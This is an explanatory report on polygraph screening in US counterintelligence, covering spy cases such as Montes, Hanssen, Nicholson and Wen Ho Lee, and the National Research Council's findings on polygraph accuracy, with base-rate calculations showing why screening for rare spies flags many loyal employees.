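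She took one polygraph during these years and passed it. The Inspector General's office blacked out the date but places the test no later than 1994. Johnson's Miami Herald article *Cuban spy passed polygraph at least once* (2002) reports that her lawyer confirmed she had passed at least one. Department rules allowed DIA examiners to ask whether she had engaged in espionage, given classified material to unauthorised people or had unauthorised contact with a foreign government. An honest answer to any of these would have exposed her, so the questions fitted her crime much better than the question about being "pitched" had fitted Ames's.

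Later accounts say that Cuban intelligence had trained her to take polygraphs. If so, her result is poor evidence of how an untrained liar would do, whereas Ames said he had received no training. The DIA did not keep its charts permanently, so nobody can now check whether her examiner missed something, as the FBI tried to do with Ames's charts. The Inspector General recommended keeping charts for at least 35 years and training all the department's examiners to recognise countermeasures. Despite her earlier pass, the government made further polygraphs a condition of her plea agreement, to check that she told the truth about her spying.

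In April 1996 a co-worker reported Montes to DIA security. Cuban jets had shot down two light aircraft flown by an exile group that February, and he suspected that she had helped Havana shape American opinion about the incident. He pointed out that she had arranged a meeting between officials and a visiting research group the day before the shootdown, and that she opposed American policy on Cuba. He had also heard that she had taken a phone call during the crisis, become agitated and gone home early. A DIA agent interviewed her in November. She relaxed once she realised he was asking about the incident, and other people at the meeting backed up her answers. The agent could not substantiate the allegations. Her next reinvestigation, under way at the same time, raised no concerns.

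The checks that eventually exposed Ames would probably not have exposed Montes. She lived in a modest flat and said she would have refused payment. She memorised what she read and wrote it down later instead of taking documents home, so guards who searched her bag would have found nothing. By 1998 investigators knew that Cuba had an agent in American intelligence, but they thought at first that the agent probably worked for the CIA. A chance connection led them to Montes in 2000, and one counterintelligence official told the Inspector General's team that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky". The FBI arrested her in September 2001.

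Larry Wu-tai Chin, a CIA translator, spied for China for about three decades. According to histories of the case, he passed a CIA polygraph in 1970, though the government has published no inquiry into his vetting comparable to those on Ames and Montes. He had retired by the time a Chinese defector's information led the FBI to investigate him, and agents arrested him in 1985.

Cuba also deceived the CIA on a much larger scale. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, the Cuban service ran a highly effective double agent programme against American intelligence from 1978 until 1987, when a defecting Cuban officer revealed it. Former intelligence officers have said that Cuba controlled most of the CIA's Cuban sources, several dozen people, and that many of them had passed polygraphs. Because these were foreign informants rather than cleared employees, the CIA could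 not check their bank records or interview their neighbours, and had more reason to rely on the polygraph. The failures can't be counted as dozens of separate trials, because a single intelligence service had chosen and prepared these people, and a method that worked for one may have worked for the rest.

### Robert Hanssen, whom the FBI never tested

Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spent most of his career working against Soviet intelligence. He sold secrets to Moscow from 1979 to 1981, from 1985 to 1991 and from 1999 until his arrest in February 2001, two months before he had to retire. The FBI never asked him to take a polygraph or fill in a financial disclosure form. It based its internal security on trust, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003).

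Hanssen's only background reinvestigation came in 1996, 20 years after he joined the FBI. Investigators on such cases did not see the employee's personnel file, security file or credit reports, and did not interview the employee. They mostly spoke to references the employee had suggested. Their job was only to collect information, and other staff did little to analyse it. The FBI later conceded that Hanssen's reinvestigation had raised several warning signs that nobody resolved. A commission led by William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, also reviewed the FBI's security after the arrest. Its 2002 report criticised the FBI for treating security as an obstacle to investigative work.

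A proper reinvestigation could have found many warning signs. In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, himself an FBI agent, told a supervisor in Chicago about $5,000 in unexplained cash in Hanssen's dresser drawer. The two men later disagreed about exactly what was said, but the supervisor did not pass the information on, and no procedure required him to. Hanssen was putting much of the KGB's money into a savings account in his own name at a bank one block from FBI headquarters. He also broke into colleagues' computers and then reported it as a demonstration of poor security. Years later, technicians found that he had tried to install password-breaking software. He said he wanted to connect a colour printer.

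The Justice Department Inspector General suggested that regular polygraphs could have deterred Hanssen or perhaps uncovered him. In one passage the report assumes that he would have failed, which is much too confident given that Ames and Montes had both passed. The argument for deterrence is stronger, because Hanssen told his debriefers that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. But he did not act as if he weighed risks carefully. In 1993 he approached a Russian military intelligence officer in a garage and said he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB. The officer's superiors complained to the American government, and the FBI opened an investigation that failed to identify him.

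Hanssen said that a meaningful financial disclosure form would have deterred him more than any other measure. This is easier to believe, because an investigator could have compared the form with his bank account. A review of his computer use might have worked even better. He made thousands of searches in the FBI's case system, including for his own name, his home address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. The system could record such searches, but the FBI reviewed the records only after an allegation. The Inspector General concluded that a review would have identified him as someone to investigate, and he could hardly have explained the searches away.

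After Ames's arrest in 1994, managers in the FBI's National Security Division proposed random polygraph tests, but the bureau's leaders refused, mainly because they feared false positives. The FBI introduced regular polygraphs only after the Hanssen case. The leaders' fear was reasonable, as the case of the innocent CIA officer investigated in 1988 had shown, but it would have been a much better reason to reject polygraphs if the FBI had made serious use of reinvestigations and financial checks instead.

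### Tests that raised an alarm

In at least one case, polygraph results helped catch a spy. Harold Nicholson began selling secrets to Russia in 1994. According to an FBI affidavit, he took three CIA polygraphs in late 1995 as part of a routine security update, and the results indicated deception about contacts with foreign intelligence services. Investigators then examined his finances and travel and found unexplained deposits around the time of his foreign trips. The FBI arrested him in November 1996, after about two and a half years of spying. The Justice Department Inspector General counts the case among the successes of the better-staffed spy hunts of the 1990s.

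Nicholson's polygraphs did what the examiners had hoped Ames's would do, but they proved nothing by themselves. The innocent officer in 1988 had also done badly on polygraphs, and financial records settled both cases. The CIA and the FBI treated Nicholson's results as a reason to check his records and did so soon afterwards, which had not happened after Ames's second test. Nicholson's bank records were also likely to show signs of spying, unlike Montes's.

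Edward Lee Howard is harder to classify. The CIA hired him in 1981 and prepared him for a posting to Moscow, but polygraphs in 1983 revealed drug use and petty theft. The agency dismissed him that May, after he had learned a good deal about its Moscow operations. He then sold what he knew to the KGB. A Soviet defector exposed him in 1985, and he fled to Moscow before the FBI could arrest him.

As far as anyone knows, Howard was not a spy when he took those tests. They revealed conduct that made him a poor choice for Moscow, and the CIA did not send him there. But dismissing him put an angry man who knew valuable secrets outside the agency's control. If the examiners had passed him, he might have stayed loyal, or spied from Moscow and done more harm. His case mainly shows that an agency needs a plan for people who fail, especially if it has already told them secrets.

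A person rejected by one agency may also be hired by another. Jonathan Pollard, who later spied for Israel, applied in 1977 to the CIA, which rejected him because of security concerns. Two years later, the US Navy hired him as an intelligence analyst. Senator William Cohen cited the case at a hearing recorded in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Counterintelligence* (1995), complaining that people could shop around among agencies for the weakest standards. Montes made a similar choice when she applied to the DIA.

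### Wrongly suspected employees

By the mid-1990s the FBI believed Russia had another source even more damaging than Ames. It decided early that this person worked for the CIA and settled on one officer. The Justice Department Inspector General refers to him only as a CIA suspect, but press reports identified him as Brian Kelley, who later spoke publicly about the case.

The Inspector General considered it understandable that he was chosen as the first suspect, because some of his behaviour was ambiguous or suspicious. But as an extensive investigation failed to find conclusive evidence of spying, the FBI squad grew more certain of his guilt, partly because its members believed an objective and scientific process had produced his name. They eventually sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that treated his guilt as beyond doubt and asked whether he could be prosecuted. Several senior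 FBI managers had serious doubts about the case and expected prosecutors to turn it down.

During the investigation, Kelley took a CIA polygraph under a pretext and passed. According to published accounts, some investigators thought this showed how well trained he was. Spies do pass polygraphs, so a pass is weak evidence of innocence. But a pass is evidence of guilt only if guilty people pass more often than innocent people, and nobody had reason to think they do. If investigators would also have taken a failure as a sign of guilt, no result could have helped Kelley.

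Hanssen found the investigation in the FBI's computer system in the spring of 1999 and learned within a day that the suspect was Kelley. He decided to warn the KGB, and later said he had wanted to "save" Kelley. The FBI pursued Kelley until late 2000, when information from a Russian source led it to Hanssen. Until then, it had not opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees in its search for the spy. The FBI later exonerated Kelley.

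Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, an Energy Department nuclear weapons laboratory, came under suspicion after intelligence suggested that China had obtained American warhead secrets. An examiner working for the department gave him a polygraph test in December 1998 and reported that he had passed, but reviewers at the department and the FBI later questioned that reading of the charts. The FBI tested him again in February 1999 and judged that he had failed. He lost his job the next month.

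Prosecutors charged Lee with mishandling classified data but never with espionage. He spent about nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count in September 2000, and the judge apologised to him for the way the government had treated him. Lee had broken security rules, but nobody proved that he had given secrets to China. People who already suspected Lee found deception in his charts where the first examiner had found none, as had happened with Ames. The suspicion was right about Ames and never substantiated about Lee, but the reviewers could not have distinguished the two situations from the charts alone.

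From 1992 to 1997, the Army and the FBI investigated allegations that David Tenenbaum, an Army engineer, was spying for Israel. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Case of Mr. David Tenenbaum* (2008), he allegedly admitted during a polygraph examination that he had disclosed classified information. Tenenbaum disputed this, and prosecutors never charged him.

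Lee's case affected thousands of employees whom nobody suspected. The Energy Department had long used polygraphs to investigate particular incidents, but it began its first screening programme in March 1999, the month Lee lost his job. The programme tested about 800 federal and contract employees in certain high-risk work, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). In October Congress made the testing compulsory and extended it to 13,000 employees. After laboratory staff protested against an earlier plan to test 3,000, the Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, said that about 800 would be enough. Congress responded in 2000 by widening the programme to about 20,000 employees. The department later reduced the number to about 16,000 by removing overlapping categories, according to the Congressional Research Service.

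The department argued that screening would deter leaks, catch them early, speed up interim clearances and give employees a quick way to clear up doubts about themselves. It also promised not to punish anyone solely because of a polygraph result. Many of the scientists were unconvinced. An association of current and retired scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory argued that the polygraph could not catch spies and would lead to false accusations. A panel of experts reporting to a House committee accepted that the polygraph was less precise than the methods scientists were used to, but considered it an essential part of a wider counterintelligence programme. In 2001 Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence.

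The events at Los Alamos were a weak argument for mass screening. Examiners had just disagreed about the best-known test in the department's history, even though it concerned a particular suspect and particular secrets. Under the new programme, examiners asked much more general questions of people with no known connection to any loss.

### The cases side by side

| Person | Checks undergone | Result | Years of spying | What exposed or cleared them |
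|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Montes | Background checks from 1980; one polygraph by 1994 | Passed, despite doubts about her honesty | 1985–2001 | Search for an unidentified Cuban agent, helped by luck |
| Larry Wu-tai Chin | CIA polygraph, reportedly in 1970 | Passed | About three decades | Chinese defector |
| The CIA's Cuban sources | Polygraphs, according to former officers | Many passed | 1978–1987 | Cuban defector |
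| Robert Hanssen | One reinvestigation, in 1996; no polygraph | Kept his access; warning signs unresolved | 1979–81, 1985–91, 1999–2001 | Information from a Russian source |
| Harold Nicholson | Three polygraphs in 1995 | Indicated deception | 1994–1996 | Polygraphs, then financial and travel records |
| Edward Lee Howard | Polygraphs in 1983 | Dismissed over drugs and theft | After his dismissal | Soviet defector |
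| Brian Kelley | Polygraph under a pretext | Passed, but remained a suspect | None | The identification of Hanssen |
| Wen Ho Lee | Polygraphs in 1998 and 1999 | First passed, then judged deceptive | None proved | Never charged with espionage |

### Why known spies cannot give an error rate

It is tempting to count the spies who passed, divide by the number tested and call the result the polygraph's failure rate. The correct calculation has the same form:

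$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{tested spies who passed}}{\text{all tested spies}}$$

Nobody knows how many spies pass or fail screening. Those who pass appear on public lists only if something else exposes them later, and those who fail appear only if the failure leads to a prosecution or a public inquiry.

Suppose that 20 spies take a polygraph, and the test passes 10 and flags 10, so its true miss rate is 50 percent. Defectors later expose 5 of the 10 who passed. Of the 10 it flagged, the agency quietly refuses jobs to 8 without ever learning that they were spies, and the other 2 end up in court. The public now knows of 7 spies, 5 of whom passed, which makes the miss rate look like 71 percent. If defectors had exposed only 1 of the spies who passed, the public would know of 3, and the rate would look like 33 percent. A list of known cases could therefore make the polygraph look either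 worse or better than it is.

The table omits undetected spies, and there may be many of them or hardly any. The known spies are probably not typical of the rest. Defectors and foreign informants exposed several of those in the table, so the list favours spies who worked for foreign services with leaks of their own. Others were caught through their money, so it also favours the greedy and careless. The official who said that Montes's capture was luck also remarked that "we only really catch the dumb spies", though he, like anyone, could only guess about the ones who got away.

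Routine catches are missing from the public cases because nobody recognises them as catches. An agency that turns down an applicant over a polygraph rarely finds out whether that person would have betrayed it. Most presumably would not have, so counting every rejection as a spy stopped would greatly exaggerate the agency's success. The public cases also don't show how many tests took place. The Department of Defense reported 8,289 counterintelligence screening tests in a single year, including 1,174 for sensitive DIA posts. Montes's test was one of many thousands over the years, but most of the people tested were presumably loyal, so they add almost no spies to the calculation.

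People deterred by the polygraph never take it. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General reported that four spies, Jonathan Pollard, Glenn Souther, James Hall and Ronald Pelton, would not have applied for a job that required a counterintelligence polygraph because they feared it would expose them. Like Ames's remark about deterrence, this claim is about what people would have done, and it is also second-hand. Souther had fled to the Soviet Union, so American investigators could not debrief him as they did Ames and Hanssen. All four spied anyway, in or after other jobs, so the polygraph may only have moved some spies from one agency to another.

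Deterrence also makes the miss rate a misleading measure of whether screening is worthwhile. If the polygraph frightens off nervous spies, those who still take it will tend to be confident or well trained, so stronger deterrence will raise the share of tested spies who pass.

The count of innocent suspects has similar gaps. The CIA officer whom investigators wrongly suspected in 1988 has never been publicly named, and others may have lost sensitive work without an inquiry that would have left a record. Kelley's innocence became clear only because the FBI identified Hanssen, who was close to retirement by then. If the Russian source had never come forward, prosecutors might still have declined the case for lack of evidence, but some investigators would probably have kept believing Kelley was the spy and counted his polygraph as another test that a spy had passed.

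## What the National Academies found about polygraph accuracy

Researchers can't calculate the polygraph's error rate from the public spy cases, but they might be able to estimate it from experiments, where they know who was told to lie. They had been running such experiments for decades when Congress asked for a review of the evidence in 2001. The National Research Council, which advises the federal government on behalf of the National Academies, appointed a committee to assess the experiments. The Department of Energy, whose screening programme was in dispute, funded the study.

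The National Research Council committee had to review research on the validity and reliability of polygraph tests, "in particular for personnel security screening". It reported that hardly anyone had studied screening, so it estimated how accurate the polygraph was in tests about specific incidents, usually mock crimes, and then considered how much of that accuracy would carry over to screening.

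### How the committee chose its evidence

The National Research Council found 217 reports describing 194 separate studies. To qualify, a study had to describe its procedure well enough for someone else to repeat it, include both guilty and innocent people, and give enough figures to calculate accuracy. The researchers had to establish the truth independently, and the people scoring the charts could not know it. Experiments also had to assign people properly to the guilty and innocent groups. Staff chose 102 studies for closer review, and two committee members rated each one.

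The National Research Council found only 57 studies that met these standards and reported usable figures. They contained 59 datasets and 3,681 examinations, of which 582 came from real investigations. Even these studies were mostly weak. On a five-point scale where 1 was best, 18 percent scored 2 or better for internal validity (how well the design ruled out other explanations for the result). Only 9 percent scored that well for relevance to real testing. Because the studies differed so much, the committee did not pool them into a single estimate. It reported medians and gave most weight to the middle half of the results.

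### The accuracy figures

The National Research Council summarised each dataset with the accuracy index, A, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.0.

| | Laboratory studies | Field studies |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 52 | 7 |
| Examinations | 3,099 | 582 |
| Median accuracy index | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Spread | Middle half from 0.81 to 0.91 | Full range from 0.711 to 0.999 |

The difference between the two medians is too small to mean much, given how widely the studies varied. On the standard curve the committee used, an index of 0.86 means an examiner with a balanced threshold would correctly classify about 78 percent of both liars and truthful people. That is much better than guessing, but the examiner would still misclassify more than one person in five.

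Accuracy in individual studies was often far from the median. Among studies whose cutoff flagged roughly 10 percent of truthful people, sensitivity ranged from 43 to 100 percent. Chance explains some of this variation, since the typical laboratory dataset covered only 48 people, but the committee thought the differences were too large for chance alone. It looked for other causes with little success. Concealed-information tests had a slightly higher median than comparison-question tests (0.88 against 0.85), but the difference was not statistically significant. Studies paid for by agencies that use the polygraph did not report higher accuracy than the rest.

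Some of the variation may come from the people reading the charts. In an experiment cited by the National Research Council, Szucko and Kleinmuntz (1981) gave the same 30 charts to six experienced interpreters, who rated their confidence that each person was guilty on an eight-category scale. If all six had used the same cutoff on that scale, the share of innocent people they flagged would have ranged from 27 to 76 percent.

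The National Research Council found no sign that polygraph tests had become more accurate, although some members of the profession had told its committee that older studies understated how well modern tests worked. The median accuracy index was 0.94 for the eight datasets reported before 1980, 0.86 for those from the 1980s and 0.85 for the 30 most recent. The index may have fallen because researchers ran stricter studies, not because the tests got worse.

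### Why the figures are probably too high

In a typical laboratory study, a student or military trainee commits a mock crime and soon afterwards denies it to a well-trained examiner. Participants who fail the test face only minor consequences. Polygraph examiners argue that such studies understate the test's accuracy, because a real criminal has more to fear from detection and should react more strongly. However, the National Research Council pointed out that an innocent person whose career is at stake also has more to fear. Two statistical reviews had linked stronger motivation to higher accuracy, but its committee thought them too limited to settle the question. Only one laboratory study of specific-incident testing gave participants a stake that mattered outside the experiment, and it was too small to help answer the question.

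The low stakes alone are therefore not enough to determine whether the laboratory figures are too high or too low. The committee made a better argument by comparing polygraphs with medical diagnostic tests, which seldom do as well in general use as in their first trials. Early trials use patients whose illness is clear-cut, and experts carry out every step. Ordinary clinics see milder cases and patients with several conditions at once. Mock crimes are similarly clear-cut, since each participant knows exactly what he or she did and did it recently.

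Field studies used real suspects, but their examiners usually knew something about the evidence. An examiner who expects guilt may question a suspect in a way that produces the expected reaction. Blind scoring by a second person does not fully solve this problem, because the first examiner's expectations may already have affected the suspect's reactions.

A more serious problem is how field researchers decide who was guilty. According to the National Research Council, they often rely on confessions, and the polygraph result can itself lead to a confession. Suppose 100 guilty suspects take the test and it flags 60. Interrogators press those 60, and 30 of them confess. The other 40 go home, and only 2 of them confess later. A researcher who counts only cases confirmed by confession has 32 guilty people, of whom the test caught 30. The polygraph appears to have a sensitivity of 94 percent, although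 it caught only 60 percent of the guilty suspects.

Innocent suspects can disappear from the records in a similar way. If an innocent person fails the test, the police may stop looking for anyone else, so the real culprit never makes the confession that would clear them. The study then doesn't count the false positive.

According to the National Research Council, none of the seven field studies established the truth about a case fully independently of the polygraph examination. The study with an almost perfect accuracy index was the doctoral dissertation of a polygraph company's president, who had developed the version of the test he was evaluating. Of his 122 tests, seven were inconclusive and none were wrong. The committee guessed that a different method of calculation, which it could have used throughout if the samples had been larger, would have raised the laboratory median by 0.02 or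 0.03. But it still concluded that the published figures overestimated real accuracy, though it could not say by how much.

A field experiment could avoid many of these problems. The National Research Council described one in which an agency would give some employees a real polygraph and others a sham version that used someone else's chart. As far as possible, neither the employee nor the examiner would know which test was real. The agency would store the results without acting on them and later establish the truth by other means. The committee found no field experiments on polygraph validity. It acknowledged that agencies might think it unethical to ignore a failed test, and that there may be no affordable way to establish who is a spy. But medical researchers had found ways around many comparable obstacles.

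### No bodily response is unique to lying

The National Research Council found weaknesses at each step of the theory that lying arouses a person and that the arousal shows in the body. Fear, anger and excitement can all arouse a truthful person. During some tasks, heart rate and skin conductance change in opposite directions, so they can't both be simple measures of a single state of arousal.

Polygraph researchers have proposed that liars react because the urge to tell the truth conflicts with the urge to hide it, because the question brings back the emotion of the original act, or because they fear punishment. Under each theory, a truthful person could react the same way. Someone who has been falsely accused in the past, for example, might respond to a relevant question with the same fear. The committee found no studies that tested these theories against one another.

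There is also a logical difficulty. An experiment measures how often liars react, but an examiner needs to know how often people who react are lying. The two probabilities are related by Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{lie} \mid \text{reaction}) = \frac{P(\text{reaction} \mid \text{lie}) \times P(\text{lie})}{P(\text{reaction})}$$

The chance that a suspect who reacts strongly is lying equals the number of liars who react strongly divided by the number of all suspects who do, for any reason. Suppose half of a group of suspects are lying, and 80 percent of the liars and 40 percent of the truthful suspects react strongly. A strong reaction then means a 67 percent chance of a lie. Lawyers call mistaking the 80 percent for that chance the prosecutor's fallacy. An examiner could safely treat a strong reaction as proof of lying only if truthful people almost never reacted that way.

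The examiner's expectations may also cause errors. The National Research Council reports that in an experiment by Elaad, Ginton and Ben-Shakhar (1994), examiners' expectations changed how they scored charts that had earlier been inconclusive, but not how they scored clear ones. A smaller study, of 28 examinations, found that expectations had no effect on results.

Race could also affect accuracy, because other research had found that stigmatised people's blood pressure showed stronger signs of threat during tests. In one set of training examinations, truthful African Americans failed significantly more often than truthful white examinees. However, nobody had published a report on those data, and a separate study of 375 tests found no reliable difference in accuracy.

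A more basic gap was the lack of construct validation, which means testing the explanation of why a test works. The National Research Council did not find "any serious effort" at it for the polygraph. The committee accepted that a test could be useful without a good theory if researchers had measured its accuracy in the setting where it would be used. Theory matters when they haven't. Engineers, for example, understand how different materials appear under X-rays, so they have grounds to expect an airport scanner to reveal a hidden object that nobody has tried before. Researchers can't easily recruit real spies for an experiment, so an agency that screens for them needs a similar understanding of how lying affects the body.

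The Energy Department's screening test shows how loose the existing theory was. Its developers justified it with the orienting response, the automatic attention that people and animals give to something new or important. But examiners review every question with the examinee beforehand, which should weaken that response. The National Research Council also noted that a test built on this theory would probably use bland comparison questions instead of ones chosen to provoke a reaction. The committee did not take the justification very seriously and thought the orienting response made more sense as a basis for concealed-information tests, which ordinary screening can't use.

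### From specific incidents to screening

Vague screening questions make it hard for both the employee and the examiner to know what a truthful answer would be. The National Research Council saw no clear and stable agreement within any federal agency that used screening about what counted as a correct result. Agencies also did not record when in the session people made admissions, so their files could not show whether the charts had contributed anything.

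Screening applicants also involves predicting future spying from past conduct. Employers could partly test those predictions by comparing new hires' polygraph scores with their later security violations. The National Research Council knew of no such study.

The few screening studies did not fill the gap. In four studies that met the committee's standards, researchers staged an offence and examiners then asked general questions about it, according to the National Research Council. The best result, an accuracy index of 0.90, came from a Defense Department study of the test that the Energy Department used. But when that test flagged a truthful participant, the examiner looked for an innocent explanation and could remove the person from the results. Participants who had lied had been told to confess as soon as the examiner confronted them, so examiners did not look for reasons to remove them.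 This procedure would have made false positives look rarer than they were. In another of the four studies, by Barland, Honts and Barger (1989), the test missed 66 percent of the guilty participants in the first of three experiments.

The only study of real screening fell short of the standards. Brownlie, Johnson and Knill (1998) examined 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport, with questions on past convictions, bankruptcy and recent marijuana use. The accuracy index was 0.81, lower than in at least three-quarters of the studies the committee had analysed. Examiners scored the tests by impression, so other examiners might not get the same results.

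The committee judged that screening was "almost certainly" less accurate than specific-incident testing. It based this mainly on the vagueness of screening questions, because there was little direct evidence. The report's executive summary places the four screening simulations within the range of other laboratory studies, but the detailed chapter calls them generally less accurate. Polygraph examiners have since published more favourable reviews of screening.

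In several of the experiments, examiners could often tell that a participant was lying about something, but not which answer was the lie. A follow-up interview may then concentrate on the wrong topic, and the examiner may accept a minor admission there and miss a serious offence elsewhere. Ames's examiner in 1986 concentrated on the question about recruitment and accepted his explanation. The committee advised training examiners to treat a reaction to one question as a possible sign of deception on any of them.

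### The committee's conclusion

The National Research Council concluded that specific-incident tests can distinguish lying from truth telling "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". That finding applies only to people like those studied who are untrained in countermeasures, and it does not extend to screening. For federal employees, the committee called polygraph accuracy "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening". Even with an accuracy index of 0.90, which the committee thought higher than the evidence supported, an agency would have to choose between flagging large numbers of loyal employees and missing most of the spies.

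The committee had further doubts because it thought countermeasures might lower the test's accuracy, especially when a foreign intelligence service had the motive and resources to prepare its people. Research did not show whether examiners could reliably detect countermeasures in practice. The committee asked federal agencies for classified research on the subject and a classified briefing but received neither, according to the National Research Council.

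### Admissions, deterrence and an inert machine

The National Research Council thought the polygraph probably had some utility, even if it could not reliably find spies. Its case that polygraphs deter misconduct was indirect. People are more careful when they think they are likely to get caught, and drug use in the armed forces fell after they introduced frequent, random drug tests. By the same reasoning, unpredictable polygraphs should deter more than scheduled ones. Polygraphs can also deter honest people, who may avoid a job because they fear failing the test by mistake.

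More evidence exists on the admissions people make during polygraph sessions. The FBI gave about 27,000 polygraphs to job applicants between 1994 and 2001 and judged more than 5,800 applicants deceptive. In almost 4,000 of those cases, the applicant admitted something disqualifying or revealed information missing from the application. Fewer than a third of the failures could have been based on the polygraph chart alone. These figures suggest that the sessions gave the FBI information it wanted, but they don't show that the machine detected lies.

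The students' admissions to a sham lie detector suggest that an inert machine might have elicited admissions as well as a real polygraph, as long as examinees believed it was real. The National Research Council committee had no evidence that a real polygraph elicits admissions more readily. It found no research that directly compared the two, which could have shown how much the charts added.

Some of the admissions may also be false. Meyer and Youngjohn (1991) showed people a fake chart with a strong reaction to a question about a minor theft they had not committed, and 17 percent then admitted to the theft. An agency that counts admissions as successes therefore needs to check them against evidence other than the chart that prompted them.

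### The danger of overconfidence

Faith in the polygraph helps it deter people, but it is dangerous among officials who rely on the results. The National Research Council worried more about this than about losing the deterrent effect, because officials who trust a pass may relax other precautions. Its committee had heard suggestions that employees paid less attention to their colleagues' behaviour where everyone took the test. The Council also reported that some agencies gave new employees who had passed a polygraph the same access to classified material as everyone else before their background investigations were finished. The CIA investigators who cleared Ames in 1991 had made a similar mistake.

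Agencies that put too much trust in a failed polygraph can drive out skilled people who have done nothing wrong. The National Research Council wanted agencies, if they used polygraph screening at all, to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, not as grounds for action against the employee. Doctors can screen with an imperfect test when a more accurate one is available for the patients it flags. Agencies had no more accurate test for spies, so they had to follow up by checking records and interviewing people, which was slow. There was also essentially no evidence on whether polygraphs provided any information about an employee beyond what those checks would have found.

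## Why a fairly accurate test fails when spies are rare

Even if the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90 in screening, which is higher than the evidence suggests, it would be a poor way to find spies because almost everyone who takes a screening test is loyal. The National Research Council illustrated this with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

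If the agency chooses a suspicious threshold that catches 80 percent of spies, the test flags 8 of the 10. It also flags 1,598 loyal employees, and nothing in the charts distinguishes them from the 8 spies. If the agency chooses a friendly threshold that catches only 20 percent of spies, the test flags just 39 loyal employees but passes 8 spies. The National Research Council also worked out a threshold in between:

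| Share of spies the threshold catches | Spies flagged | Spies passed | Loyal employees flagged | Spies as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (suspicious) | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 340 | 1.4% |
| 20% (friendly) | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

As the threshold gets stricter, each extra spy caught means flagging more loyal people. Moving from the friendly threshold to the middle one catches 3 more spies and flags 301 more loyal people, or about 100 for each extra spy. Moving from the middle threshold to the suspicious one catches another 3 spies and flags about 420 more loyal people for each.

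The friendly test classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but passing everyone untested would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

Nobody knows how many spies a real agency employs, but the National Research Council thought the share was almost certainly far below 1 percent. It counted one major spy caught among the perhaps 100,000 agents who had ever worked for the FBI. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, the suspicious threshold would flag about 2,000 loyal people for every spy it caught, instead of about 200. Lesser offences, such as telling a spouse something classified, are probably much more common, so a flagged employee is more likely to have committed one of those than to be a spy.

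### Where the numbers come from

The calculation uses a simple model, which the National Research Council also used to estimate accuracy from small studies. Each test produces a score, and a higher score suggests deception. Loyal employees' scores form a bell curve, and spies' scores form another of the same width, centred on a higher score. The distance between the two centres is called d′ ("d prime") and is given in standard deviations, the usual measure of a curve's spread. The larger d′ is, the less the curves overlap.

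The accuracy index, A, is the chance that a random spy scores higher than a random loyal employee. On average the spy scores d′ higher. Because both scores vary, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the difference is greater than zero is therefore:

$$A = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below x. An A of 0.90 corresponds to a d′ of 1.81.

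Next, the agency decides what share of spies it wants to catch, which is the test's sensitivity. The inverse function, Φ⁻¹, converts a share back into a point on the curve:

$$z = \Phi^{-1}(\text{sensitivity})$$

The number z is how far below the centre of the spies' curve the threshold must lie. For a sensitivity of 80 percent, z is 0.84. If the loyal employees' curve is centred on 0, the spies' curve is centred on d′ and the threshold lies at d′ − z. The false positive rate is the share of loyal employees who score above that point. Because the curve is symmetrical, this equals:

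$$\text{false positive rate} = \Phi(z - d')$$

In the example, z − d′ is 0.84 − 1.81, or −0.97, which gives a false positive rate of 16.6 percent, or about 1,660 of the 9,990 loyal employees. The committee's figure of 1,598 matches a rate of 16 percent. For the friendly threshold, z is −0.84 and the false positive rate is about 0.4 percent, or roughly 40 people.

For a given d′, an agency must accept a larger z to catch more spies, which always means more false positives. Only a more accurate test, with a larger d′, can both catch more spies and produce fewer false positives. To catch 8 of the 10 spies while flagging only 8 loyal people, the test would have to be far more accurate, with a d′ of about 4 and an accuracy index of about 0.998, compared with the laboratory median of 0.86.

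Real polygraph scores may not form two bell curves of equal width. The National Research Council chose that model for convenience and warned against taking the exact results literally, though it thought any other credible curves would give numbers of the same order of magnitude. The friendly threshold is the least certain part of the example because it depends on the far edge of the loyal employees' curve. A typical laboratory study, with 48 people, is too small to show whether 4 in 1,000 loyal people would score that high.

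### Criminal suspects and employees

The false positive index is the number of innocent people a test flags for each guilty person it catches. Writing b for the base rate:

$$\text{false positive index} = \frac{\text{false positive rate} \times (1 - b)}{\text{sensitivity} \times b}$$

The chance that a flagged person is guilty is 1 divided by (1 + the index). In the example, the index at the suspicious threshold is about 200, so the chance is about 1 in 200.

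The same test can do far better in a criminal investigation. A test with an accuracy index of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of the guilty has a false positive rate of 11.7 percent. If police give it to 10,000 suspects, half of them guilty, it flags 2,500 guilty people and about 585 innocent ones, so 81 percent of those it flags are guilty. If an agency gives the same test to 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, it flags 5 spies and about 1,170 loyal people, so only 0.4 percent of those it flags are spies.

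The National Research Council calculated the index for a range of tests and base rates. With the threshold again catching half of the guilty, the results were:

| Base rate | A = 0.90 | A = 0.80 | A = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 70 | 232 | 411 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.0 | 23 | 41 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.63 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

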